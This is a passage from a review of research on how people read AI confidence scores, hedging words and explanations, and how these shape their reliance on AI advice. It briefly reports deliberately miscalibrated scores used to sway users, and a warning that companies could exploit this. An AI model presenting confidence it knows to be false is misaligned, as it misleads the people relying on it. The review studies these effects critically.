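Hedges avoid percentages, but people have to guess how much doubt a word expresses. Gigerenzer and colleagues found that the Dutch meteorological institute's website used "possible" for any chance of rain between 30% and 70%, so the word covered both days when rain was unlikely and days when it was likely. The website also printed "in some places" beside the word, which encouraged readers to mistake the probability for the share of the country that would get rain.

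Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the average probabilities that people in earlier psychological studies assigned to 115 words and phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. "Impossible" averaged 0%, "tossup" 50% and "definite" 99%. These averages are useful for comparing phrases, but they don't show how any one reader will interpret a phrase. Replies with several hedges are even harder to interpret. Duan and colleagues cite research by Budescu and Wallsten (1995) in which listeners tended to average several probability words in one statement into a single value. If a chatbot calls its answer "very likely" and then adds a weaker phrase out of caution, the reader may come away with a lower estimate than either the first phrase or the chatbot's accuracy would justify.

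Duan and colleagues then tested whether language models use these words as people do. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, which newer models have since overtaken, to answer questions and express their doubt in words. They converted the words into numbers using the human averages and checked whether wrong answers tended to come with more doubtful words than right ones. The words separated right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems.

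The models often used words such as "possible" for answers that were much more certain than people would take the word to mean. A user who reads the word in its ordinary sense will be too sceptical and may reject good advice. Teaching people what probability words mean would not help, because this user already understands the word correctly.

Duan and colleagues instead calculate a separate value for each word and each model, based on how often the model's answers are right when it uses that word. Software can use these values to convert words into numbers, but a person reading the chatbot's reply still sees only "possible" unless the company changes the wording or prints the number.

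### Watching people use AI uncertainty information

*Understanding Uncertainty* (Prabhudesai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studied how lay people perceive and interpret uncertainty information when making decisions with AI. Later papers cite the study mainly for how people responded to the information, and less for how they interpreted it. Markus and colleagues report that users had to slow down to process it. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from rules of thumb to more analytical reasoning. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) cites the study as evidence that uncertainty information makes people more vigilant.

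Slowing down gives people more time to notice that the advice looks wrong, even if they misread the score. Part of the benefit might therefore come from the effort of reading the display, and a display that people could read at a glance might lose that part. However, the evidence is qualitative, so it shows that people can react this way, but not how often they do or how much their decisions improve.

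Scores are more complicated to read when an AI system ranks several answers. In an experiment by Markus and colleagues, 104 people acted as customer-service workers and matched emails about Wi-Fi adapters to one of eight prepared replies. The AI ranked the replies by how likely they were to fit. About half the participants saw decimal scores, and the rest saw traffic lights. The researchers told everyone that the top-ranked reply was right 80% of the time. For two of the ten emails, the correct reply ranked second.

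The displays had opposite effects on those two emails. For one email, the top two replies scored 0.57 and 0.43, and both had a yellow light. Of the 51 people who saw traffic lights, 45 found the correct reply, compared with 35 of the 53 who saw numbers. For the other email, the top two replies scored 0.50 and 0.24, and their lights were yellow and red. Of the 53 people who saw numbers, 51 found the correct reply, compared with 41 or 43 of the 51 who saw lights (the paper is inconsistent about which email this was).

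The cut-off points for the colours could explain both results. Two yellow lights made the replies look equally good and left people to decide from the email itself, whereas a red light steered them away from the correct reply. But the two emails may also have differed in difficulty, and everyone saw them in the same order.

Participants who chose the reply with a score of 0.57 may have understood the scores. If the scores were calibrated, that reply was more likely to be correct, and someone with only the scores to go on should have picked it. Counting correct replies therefore cannot show who understood the scores. Asking participants how often a reply with a score of 0.57 is correct would have tested this directly. Their answers might also have shown whether they confused that score with the 80% accuracy of top-ranked replies in general, another easy mistake.

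People can also use their own knowledge to choose between several answers. *Combining Uncertainty Information With AI Recommendations Supports Calibration With Domain Knowledge* asked people to identify plants and animals in photographs and showed them the AI's probability for each possible label. Bussone and colleagues had recommended much the same for diagnoses. A doctor who sees 57% for one disease and 43% for another knows which other disease to rule out, but couldn't tell this from a single score of 57%.

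### Doubt that more data could remove

An AI system can be unsure for two reasons, which Holstein and colleagues illustrate with an estate agent who knows rural houses and has to price a luxury home in a city. The agent may be unsure because they have seen few homes like it. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more examples would reduce it. The agent may also be unsure because similar homes sell for different prices, depending on who happens to be buying. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more examples of the same kind would not remove it. New information about each house might remove some of it, because some of the apparent randomness comes from features that nobody recorded.

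A single confidence score does not show whether the uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data or from ambiguity in the case itself. A skin-cancer app might give a low score because its training images included few lesions of that type, or because a harmless lesion and a dangerous one can look the same in a photograph.

Holstein and colleagues ran two experiments, with 80 participants each, to test whether the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty affects how far people follow AI advice. Participants estimated the price of a home, saw the AI's estimate as a range, and could then revise their own. In the first experiment, the researchers described the AI's uncertainty as "data uncertainty" (aleatoric) to half of the participants and as "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic) to the other half.

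People moved less towards the AI's estimate when its range was wider. This was sensible, because the researchers had built larger errors into the wider ranges. The stated reason for the doubt made no measurable difference.

Gaertig and Simmons had found no such reaction to width, but they gave their narrow and wide intervals different probabilities, so both could describe the same forecast. Each participant in the house-price experiment also saw 12 ranges of varying width and could compare them.

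In the second experiment, half of the participants saw only the range. The others also saw a rating of each kind of uncertainty, from very low to very high. On average, the group with only the range moved 48% of the way towards the AI's estimate and the group with the ratings moved 45%, not a reliable difference. But people who saw the ratings moved 88% of the way when both kinds of uncertainty were rated very low and 18% when both were rated very high. Again, neither kind of uncertainty reduced how far people moved measurably more than the other.

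An exploratory analysis suggested one advantage of separate ratings. When uncertainty was high, people who saw the ratings rejected the advice outright more often than people who saw only the range. The difference was statistically significant for data uncertainty and just short of significance for knowledge uncertainty.

These results don't show how many ordinary users understand the distinction, because all participants first took a tutorial on it and answered questions. The researchers excluded anyone who still made mistakes on a second attempt.

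These people may have understood the two kinds of uncertainty and still treated them alike. If two estimates are equally likely to be far off, they deserve the same weight, whatever the cause. The cause matters more for deciding what to do next. If an agent lacks experience, a buyer can ask someone who knows the area, but a second agent can do little about an unpredictable market. Participants in the experiments couldn't seek more information, so the distinction had little practical use for them.

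### Feeling that one understands

People can be wrong about whether they understand a probability. Many participants in the rain survey felt they knew what a 30% chance of rain meant, then found they couldn't explain it. People who think they understand a probability have no reason to ask what it means, and the speaker may not notice the problem either. The psychiatrist who prescribed Prozac had never checked what his patients took the percentage to mean. Bussone's clinicians were safer in this respect because they realised they were unsure and asked.

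When AI researchers assess understanding at all, they often rely on ratings, as Cao and colleagues did. In their 2021 review, Lai and colleagues called it an open question whether decision-makers can properly understand AI uncertainty estimates. The later AI experiments described here have done little to answer it. Holstein and colleagues asked questions with right and wrong answers but used them to screen participants, and Markus and colleagues inferred understanding from task performance.

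A proper test would ask people to apply a score as well as define it. It could ask how many of 100 answers scored at 72% are likely to be wrong, or whether one wrong answer at 90% proves that the scores are faulty. It should also ask whether to follow advice scored at 65% on cases that the person gets right 60% of the time alone. Someone who understands calibrated scores well enough to get full marks could still make bad decisions with a real system if they don't notice that its scores are miscalibrated.

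### Why weather forecasts may be easier to use

The most encouraging evidence about lay people comes from weather research. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc's University of Washington dissertation, describes a small body of work suggesting that non-experts can use probabilities in forecasts effectively, contrary to what much earlier psychology implied. Susan Joslyn, who supervised the dissertation, also led a study that asked 450 students what such forecasts mean. Begley's *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy* reports Joslyn's estimate that only about half of the population knows that a 20% chance of rain means rain on 20% of days with the same atmospheric conditions.

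These findings are compatible, because using a forecast takes less knowledge than defining it. A person deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know that 70% is a better reason to take one than 20%. That is true under all three readings in the rain survey, which may be why people who chose different readings gave such similar answers about umbrellas.

Using AI advice often takes more judgment than using a weather forecast. Most people have no forecast of their own, so they can compare the chance of rain directly with the nuisance of carrying an umbrella. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from an AI system usually has their own diagnosis too, and cannot choose between the two from the confidence score alone.

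People also see weather forecasts every day and know by the next evening whether it rained. They can therefore learn that rain is fairly rare after a forecast of 10% and common after one of 80%, even if they have never thought about reference classes. A chatbot user may never find out whether an answer was right, and may ask about medicine one day and tax the next, with different accuracy in each. Meteorologists also check their probabilities against how often it rained, but a user cannot assume that anyone has done the same for a chatbot's scores.

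However, seeing many forecasts does not by itself teach people what they mean. Newspapers and broadcasters had given rain probabilities in New York since 1965 and in Amsterdam since 1975, but most people in Amsterdam still chose a wrong reading. Across the five cities, people who had lived with such forecasts for a larger share of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the correct reading (a correlation of 0.2). If familiarity helps, it is probably because people learn how often events happen at each percentage, which requires seeing the outcomes. The weather evidence therefore applies best to AI users who handle many similar cases and soon learn which answers were right. It is a weaker guide to what someone will do with a score on a single medical question.

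## Experiments with confidence scores

In some experiments, people followed the AI more often when its confidence score was high than when it was low, but their decisions did not improve. Designers expect that following the AI in this way will lead to better decisions.

In a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, participants followed the AI more readily when its confidence was higher, but showing the score did not measurably improve their final decisions. According to Cao and colleagues, the score appeared as a frequency, so confusion over percentages is unlikely to explain the result. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the benefit of showing the score may depend on whether people know enough that the AI does not.

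Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, showed people several performance figures at once. The confidence score on each prediction affected how accurate people thought the model was, but the model's overall accuracy, both stated and observed, had more influence on whether they followed its predictions. People who go by overall accuracy will tend to follow the system at about the same rate whatever the score, like the flat follower in the worked example.

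Cao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people relied on the AI more when they were told its accuracy, whatever the figure was. This happened even when the stated accuracy was 50% on questions with two possible answers, which is no better than chance.

### Fifteen skin images and four displays

Cao and colleagues tested whether a better display would help. They recruited 50 people, mostly young and well educated, none trained in diagnosing skin cancer. Participants first memorised five warning signs. For each of 15 images, they answered "benign" or "cancer", gave their confidence from 0 to 100, saw the AI's answer and then answered again. They never learned whether they had been right. The AI was right on 12 of the 15 images.

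Each participant saw one of four displays throughout:

- the AI's answer with no score
- a raw percentage straight from the model, such as 82
- a calibrated percentage, such as 72
- a frequency, which stated that in 100 similar samples the AI "would predict 72 to be benign" and that "51 out of the 72 would actually be benign".

The raw scores averaged 88%, although the AI was right only 80% of the time. Calibration lowered the average to 80%.

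With the frequency display, participants who disagreed with the AI were more likely to switch to its answer when the model was more confident (p < 0.001). With either percentage display, or with no score, switching was not measurably related to the model's confidence.

Self-reported understanding, however, did not differ significantly between the three displays. When participants rated their agreement with the statement "I understood the model confidence in the suggestions" on a five-point scale, the averages were 3.31 for the raw percentage, 3.77 for the calibrated percentage and 3.54 for the frequency. The group that saw the calibrated percentage gave the highest average rating but did not measurably use the score, so asking users which display is clearest would have been a poor way to choose between the three.

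None of the displays measurably reduced overreliance. The table counts only cases where the AI was wrong and the participant had started with the right answer.

| Display | Switched to the AI's wrong answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 8 of 18 | 44% |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 | 61% |
| Frequency | 12 of 21 | 57% |

The experiment showed no sign that scores protected people from wrong advice, but these counts are too small to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. If every decision were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the frequency display compared with no score would run from 19 percentage points less switching to 44 points more. The real interval is wider because the decisions came from a small number of people looking at the same three images.

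The paper's counts also show that, across all four displays, participants as a group switched to the AI's answer about as often when it was wrong (46 of 86 cases, 53%) as when it was right (154 of 289, also 53%). They got 53% of the images right before seeing the advice and 67% afterwards, but would have got 80% right by always accepting it. They rejected right advice 135 times and gave up a right answer for a wrong one 46 times, so they lost about three times as many right answers to underreliance as to overreliance.

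Cao and colleagues also report that participants followed wrong advice 73% of the time, but that figure follows the older convention, so it includes mistakes participants had already made.

The frequency group followed the score more closely but still accepted wrong answers, partly because the score did not reliably show when the AI was wrong. The three wrong answers had raw scores of 94%, 82% and 64%. In the 94% case, the AI called a cancer benign. Seven of the 12 right answers had lower scores than this, so a participant who trusted high scores would have accepted the mistake. Before seeing the advice, 43 of the 50 participants correctly identified this cancer, but 20 of them then switched to "benign".

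The frequency display did have one useful effect, which was to lower participants' confidence when they and the AI made the same mistake. In those cases, their confidence fell by 2.5 points on average with the frequency, but rose by 10 with a raw percentage and by 13 with no score. Outside the experiment, someone less sure that a mole is harmless might show it to a doctor. Participants didn't have that option, so their final answers could not reflect this benefit.

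In an exploratory analysis, participants' confidence in their first answer predicted whether they would switch better than the AI's score did. Holstein and colleagues cite a similar finding by Cau and colleagues, that people's own uncertainty affects how much they rely on uncertain AI advice. Cao and colleagues found that participants who said they were familiar with probability and statistics were more likely to switch. These participants may not have used the scores better, because the analysis did not separate right advice from wrong.

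### What "51 out of the 72" means

The wording of the frequency display does not match how the AI works. Cao and colleagues multiplied a calibrated score of 72% by 100 to get the number of images that the AI would call benign. They then took 72% of those 72 images to get 51.84, which the display showed as 51. A participant who divides 51 by 72 gets 71%, which is close to the calibrated score.

The problem is the first number. The "samples like this" are images that the model gives the same score. An ordinary classifier labels every image above a fixed cut-off, such as 50%, as benign, so it would label all 100 of these images benign and be right about 72. The calculation by Cao and colleagues fits a system that randomly picks 72 of the images to label benign and labels the other 28 cancer.

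| Out of 100 images scored at 72% benign | System implied by the display | Classifier with a fixed cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Called benign, and benign | 52 | 72 |
| Called benign, but cancer | 20 | 28 |
| Called cancer, but benign | 20 | 0 |
| Called cancer, and cancer | 8 | 0 |
| Right answers | 60 | 72 |

Someone who takes the display literally will think the AI would call 28 very similar images cancer, and may reasonably conclude the AI is erratic. Someone in a hurry may see "100" and "51" and think the mole has a 51% chance of being benign. A clearer version would be: "Of 100 images that the AI scores like this one, 72 are benign and 28 are cancer."

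The calculation also exaggerates differences between scores. The second count depends on the square of the score, so when the score falls from 90% to 60%, the count falls from 81 to 36. This exaggeration, rather than the use of frequencies, could explain why participants responded to the score. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, so it is weaker evidence for frequency formats than it first appears. To separate them, researchers would need to compare the percentage with the clearer version above.

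### Scores that are too high or too low

A user who understands what "80%" means will still be misled if the AI is right only 70% of the time. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice such a mismatch. In the first experiment, 126 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, both before and after seeing the AI's answer and confidence score. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence score was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

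After ten practice photographs, participants read a definition of each kind of AI and said whether theirs was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI (26%) and 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI (29%) answered correctly. Random guessing would have been right about 33% of the time. Most people in both groups thought the scores were appropriate.

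However, participants had almost no way to find out, because nobody told them which answers were right. Even feedback on all ten photographs would have helped little. Over ten answers, the observed accuracy of a system that is right 70% of the time has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which is larger than the 10-point gap participants were supposed to notice. It takes about 84 answers to bring two standard errors down to 10 points. The result therefore shows that people tend to take scores at face value when they cannot check them, but it does not show that they ignore evidence of miscalibration.

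Miscalibrated scores led to worse decisions on the 30 photographs that followed.

| Average score (the AI was right 70% of the time) | Switched to wrong advice | Did not switch to right advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

The numbers in the third column look high because its definition appears to count people who already had the right answer and so had no reason to switch. The differences between groups are more informative. Compared with the matching scores, inflated scores made people accept more wrong advice but no more right advice. Scores that were too low made people reject more right advice but no more wrong advice.

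The matching scores were only loosely calibrated. Li and colleagues made the average score equal the AI's accuracy and let individual scores vary by up to 15 points either way. They do not report whether answers with higher scores were right more often.

People who saw inflated scores followed more wrong advice because they believed the scores, and learning how to interpret probabilities would not have shown them that the scores were too high.

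A second experiment, with another 126 people, tested whether a warning would help. Before the practice photographs, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also received feedback after each photograph and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end of the practice. This time 74% recognised the overconfident AI and 76% the underconfident one, so about a quarter still answered wrongly despite having been told the answer.

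People warned about the overconfident AI switched to wrong advice less often than those in the first experiment who had no warning (32% compared with 41%). But they also more often failed to switch to right advice (80% compared with 73%), and their accuracy did not measurably improve. Their trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the predictions were as accurate as before. They seem to have treated the warning as a reason to distrust the AI in general instead of taking about ten points off each confidence score.

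The warning may have encouraged this reaction, because its example described an AI that was right 70% of the time when it claimed 90%, a gap twice as large as the real one. People who learned that their AI was underconfident should have trusted its answers more than the scores suggested, but they did not follow its advice measurably more often than people without the warning. These participants could mostly recognize that the scores were wrong, but not correct for them.

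### More agreement or better decisions?

*When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) found that showing people an AI model's uncertainty brought their estimates closer to the model's, even when the uncertainty was high. In the study, 190 people estimated the monthly rent of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before and after seeing a model's estimate. One group saw only the estimate. The other four also saw a curve of possible rents, which was narrow for one group, wide for another, lopsided for the third and split into two peaks for the fourth.

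People who saw a curve ended up $49 closer to the model's estimate on average than people who saw none (p = 0.004). People who saw the narrow curve ended up closest, but those who saw the wide or two-peaked curves were also closer than those who saw none. The evidence that the five displays differed was marginal (p = 0.07), and there was no measurable difference in how far people moved from their first estimate.

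In the first version of the paper, from 2020, McGrath and colleagues called uncertainty "an effective tool for persuading humans to agree with model predictions". That version covered only the first 95 participants, and its comparison of the five displays was already marginal (p = 0.07). The final version added 95 people recruited online and directly compared showing any curve with showing none. It drops the language of persuasion and recommends caution. This wording is fairer, even though the final version has stronger evidence for the basic effect.

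This study cannot show whether the extra agreement was good or bad, because it had no right answers independent of the model's estimates. The researchers drew the curves by hand. They calculated bonuses as if the model's estimates were the true rents, and under that rule nobody could overrely on the model.

Participants may also have had good reasons to move towards an uncertain estimate. In the practice round, they saw the model miss the true rent by $84, $40 and $510. The typical size of those errors (their root mean square) is about $300, which is more than the $250 standard deviation of even the wide curve. The wide curve could therefore have reassured someone who had just seen the $510 miss. The two-peaked curve put very little probability on the model's estimate, which lay between the peaks, but guessing halfway between two equally likely peaks is still a sensible way to keep the expected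 error small.

The width of a display is also hard to judge without others to compare it with. Participants in the house-price experiment by Holstein and colleagues could compare ranges and relied less on the wider ones, but that experiment had no group without a range. The two findings are therefore compatible, because showing some uncertainty may raise reliance overall while people who can compare displays may still rely less on the more uncertain estimates. Prior experience with such displays might also help. In an exploratory analysis, McGrath and colleagues found that people who had worked extensively with machine learning moved further towards the model when shown the narrow curve than when shown any other display, while the rest showed no clear pattern. But the analysis included only 52 experts, spread over five displays.

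Displaying uncertainty can also lower people's agreement with a model. McGrath and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Leffrang and Müller that used forecasts of hospital beds occupied by COVID-19 patients. People were less willing to follow the model when the display made its uncertainty more conspicuous.

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that scores can improve accuracy. In its first experiment, 445 people made 40 yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a student would pass, based on profiles from census, credit or school records. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's prediction, and a third also saw how uncertain that prediction was. Everyone found out after each answer whether it was right.

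Showing people the prediction improved their accuracy a great deal, and adding the uncertainty improved it a little more (p = 0.049). People's confidence in their own answers also matched their accuracy better. They did not take measurably longer to answer, so the benefit probably did not come from slowing down. The experiment was large and the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, but a p-value this close to 0.05 leaves real doubt about whether the extra gain would replicate. Their second experiment, with 600 people, compared four ways of displaying uncertainty and found no measurable difference in accuracy. It had no group without uncertainty information, so it could not confirm the extra gain.

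Marusich and colleagues suggest that earlier studies got mixed results partly because those studies' confidence scores were poorly calibrated. They used the right answers to select and check their own uncertainty estimates, which a real product could not do for new cases. The check also proves less than they suggest, because it cannot show that the estimates were calibrated. For each case, they calculated a Brier score, the squared difference between the AI's probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over slightly altered copies of the case. Brier scores were low when the AI was right and high when it was wrong. But on a yes-or-no question, a single probability gives a Brier score below 0.25 exactly when the AI favours the right answer, so an AI that reported 99% confidence in every answer would pass the same check.

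McGrath's study found that uncertainty information made people agree more with an AI system, while Marusich's found that it improved their decisions. Much of this apparent difference could come from the tasks. In Marusich's first experiment, only 7 of the 148 people who saw uncertainty information were more accurate than the AI predictions they received, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw predictions alone. Almost everyone would have done at least as well by always following the AI, so simply raising agreement, as uncertainty information did in McGrath's study, would also raise accuracy. Marusich and colleagues report accuracy but not how often people followed right and wrong advice, so their results cannot show whether people became more selective.

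Marusich's participants also had little to gain from being selective about when to follow the AI, because they had the same information about each case as it did. Selectiveness could help more in the skin-image experiment, where most participants started with the right answer on two of the AI's three mistakes. But those participants received no feedback, so they could not learn how reliable a given score was, while Marusich's participants could adjust after every answer. A better test of confidence scores would use cases in which people know something the AI does not, and would give them enough feedback to learn when its score is a good guide.

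### When a calibrated score points the wrong way

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score can mislead people about which answers to accept, because it reflects the AI's average accuracy across all answers with that score. The AI may be right much less often when the user disagrees with it. The following invented example shows how this can happen.

| | Answers scored 90% | Answers scored 70% |
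|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 100 |
| AI right | 90 | 70 |
| User right alone | 96 | 50 |
| User and AI disagree | 12 | 40 |
| AI right when they disagree | 3 (25%) | 30 (75%) |

Both scores are calibrated, but when the user disagrees with the AI, they should reject the answers scored at 90% and accept those scored at 70%. That policy gives 166 right answers out of 200. The natural rule of trusting high scores and doubting low ones gives only 140, fewer than always following the AI (160) or always ignoring it (146).

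Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) formalize this problem in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They show that the best policy sometimes requires people to put more trust in an answer with a lower score, and argue that even a rational user is unlikely to discover such a policy. They propose calibrating the AI's score separately for different levels of user confidence. In the example, the AI's 90% would become 25% once the user's disagreement was taken into account. A higher adjusted score would then be a better reason to follow the AI, as people expect. However, this method requires the user's judgment first, and many products give their answer straight away.

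In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) deliberately made an AI system overconfident by adjusting its scores using a model of how people respond to them. According to Cao and colleagues, people made more accurate final decisions with these scores than with calibrated ones. If people react too weakly to a score, exaggerating it can bring their behaviour closer to what the true score would justify.

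Vodrahalli and colleagues chose their changes to suit people's behaviour, whereas Li and colleagues raised the average score by ten points without that aim. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict, since overconfident scores reduced the benefit of the advice in Li's experiment. An adjustment that helps people who underreact will harm those who already take the score at face value. Adjusting scores also means showing users a number the company knows to be wrong. Li and colleagues warn that a company with a stake in the outcome could use the same technique to steer people into choices that harm them.

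### Which decision is the right one?

Several of these experiments are open to Hullman, Kale and Hartline's objection that participants need to know how their choices will be scored before anyone can call those choices biased.

Suppose the AI in the skin-image task calls a mole benign with a calibrated score of 72%, which leaves a 28% chance of cancer. If missing a cancer is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm (72 divided by 28), answering "cancer" is the better choice. Many people would consider it far worse than that, so they could understand the score perfectly and still reject the AI's answer.

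Cao and colleagues counted every such rejection of correct advice as a mistake. By their counts, in 129 of the 135 cases participants insisted that a harmless mole was cancer. The researchers suspected that participants worried more about missing a cancer than about raising a false alarm. But every participant received the same $8 gift card, and the experiment set no penalty for either mistake. Some of the apparent underreliance may therefore have been reasonable caution, but the experiment does not show how much.

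Payment can also reward the wrong behaviour. McGrath and colleagues gave a $30 bonus to the three people with the most accurate estimates in each phase of their study. Someone trying to finish in the top three out of about 95 may do better with a bold guess than with the most sensible one, especially if most others stay close to the model's estimate.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raises a related difficulty with prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers designed to include the right one a stated share of the time. It is unclear how this guarantee relates to what the person using the list is trying to achieve. A doctor may want a list that never leaves out a dangerous disease, even if it contains several unlikely ones, but under a 90% guarantee, leaving out cancer counts the same as leaving out a rash.

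## Experiments with explanations

A confidence score does not let users check whether a particular answer is wrong. Designers hoped that explanations would, because users can compare an AI system's reasons with what they already know, and a wrong answer should often come with a reason that looks wrong.

Explanations can reduce overreliance only if people examine the reasons given and can tell when they are bad. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that examining an explanation takes effort, so people may instead judge it by how fluent it sounds, or trust a system more simply because it offers one. A chatbot's explanation also presents reasons to believe its answer, but may not describe how the model reached it.

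Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent, faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and useful if it helps people achieve their goals. A plausible explanation that is neither faithful nor useful can make a wrong answer more convincing.

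### Accepting right and wrong answers alike

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations add anything to a confidence score. It used the law-school questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed and two easier tasks, judging whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive or negative. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and analysed data from about 100 for each version of each task.

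The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so always following it was not an easy way to score well. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law-school questions. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right, and they earned more for doing well.

On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score got 89%, which was better than either people or the AI alone. People who also saw highlights on the words supporting the AI's answer got 88%. Explanations made no measurable difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

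On the beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, people who saw explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on the book reviews unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught participants to rely on the AI less.

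The confidence scores were hard to improve on because they were informative. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 answers it was most confident about, but on only 18 of the other 25. Some participants set their own cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%, and distrusted answers below it. However, no group saw the AI's answer without a score, so the experiment cannot show how much the scores helped.

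Bansal and colleagues also tried a design that highlighted evidence against the AI's answer when its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but they did not get much better at choosing which answers to reject, and their overall accuracy did not measurably improve.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with language-model answers. They gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Half of the answers were wrong, and the researchers did not tell participants which ones.

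| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy if the AI were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

The two accuracy columns follow from the agreement figures. The last one assumes that people would treat right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment.

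When people saw only the answer, they agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that people in an earlier test got wrong more than half the time, so the wrong answer often seemed more natural.

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, so they increased overreliance. Average accuracy still rose slightly because agreement with right answers rose more. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, explanations would raise accuracy by about nine points. Explanations can therefore improve decisions overall even though they make people more likely to accept each mistake. That may be acceptable for trivia, but not where a single mistake does serious harm.

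Sources worked differently, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones.

### The explanations people prefer

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people decide better with the explanations they like. Participants looked at photographs of 24 meals and judged whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time explained its answers by either showing four meals it had identified as similar or listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

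The researchers first asked 183 people to predict the AI's answer from its explanation. This is a proxy task, a simplified test that stands in for the real decision, and researchers often use such tasks to measure how well people understand a system. Participants predicted correctly 64% of the time with either explanation, and 62% said they would prefer the AI that showed similar meals.

In the real task, participants made the decision themselves. Of the 102 people in this experiment, 65 used both kinds of explanation, one after the other. This time, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, 65% trusted it more and 68% found it more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time if it showed similar meals and 48% if it listed ingredients (p = 0.01). When the AI was right, the two explanations did not differ measurably.

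Performance on the proxy task did not reveal this difference. People's ratings of how well they understood the AI's recommendations didn't either, as they were about the same for both explanations. People preferred the more protective design in the proxy task, but they preferred the other one when they had a real decision to make.

The experiment is weaker evidence that explanations improve accuracy in general. People who saw explanations got 74% right, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's answers (p = 0.02). But the test's degrees of freedom show that it treated about 2,000 answers as independent, although the group without explanations had only 19 people. Someone who always followed the AI would have gotten 75% right.

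Buçinca and colleagues also watched 11 people think aloud while doing the real task. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that thinking aloud made people examine the explanations more carefully. The clinicians in Bussone's study also thought aloud, so they may have questioned the certainty percentage more than they would at work.

For some participants, Bansal and colleagues also replaced the AI's highlights with phrases that a researcher picked by hand. More people found these explanations useful than the AI's own (53% compared with 38% on the beer reviews, and 50% compared with 40% on the book reviews), but accuracy did not measurably differ on either task.

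In Kim's study, a wrong answer could pass unnoticed because its explanation seemed as good as a right answer's. Without sources, people rated how well explanations justified the answer at an average of 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made people less curious. When the AI was wrong, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if they saw only the answer, compared with 28% if they saw an explanation. People may stop looking for mistakes once they feel that an answer has been justified.

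### The cost of checking

Explanations can reduce overreliance if they make it easy enough to find the AI's mistakes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people choose, not always consciously, between accepting an answer, checking it and doing the task themselves. They weigh the effort and time each option takes against the value of being right.

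On this account, an explanation helps only if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the explanations in earlier experiments often did not meet this condition. For example, reading a written argument about a law-school question can take about as much effort as answering the question.

A simple calculation, not from their paper, illustrates the account. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a careful check always finds the right answer. Checking then raises the chance of being right by 20 percentage points. If a right answer earns 50 cents, the check is worth 10 cents on average, which pays for 30 seconds of work at a rate of $4 for 20 minutes. If a right answer earns one cent, the check is worth a fifth of a cent, which pays for less than one second.

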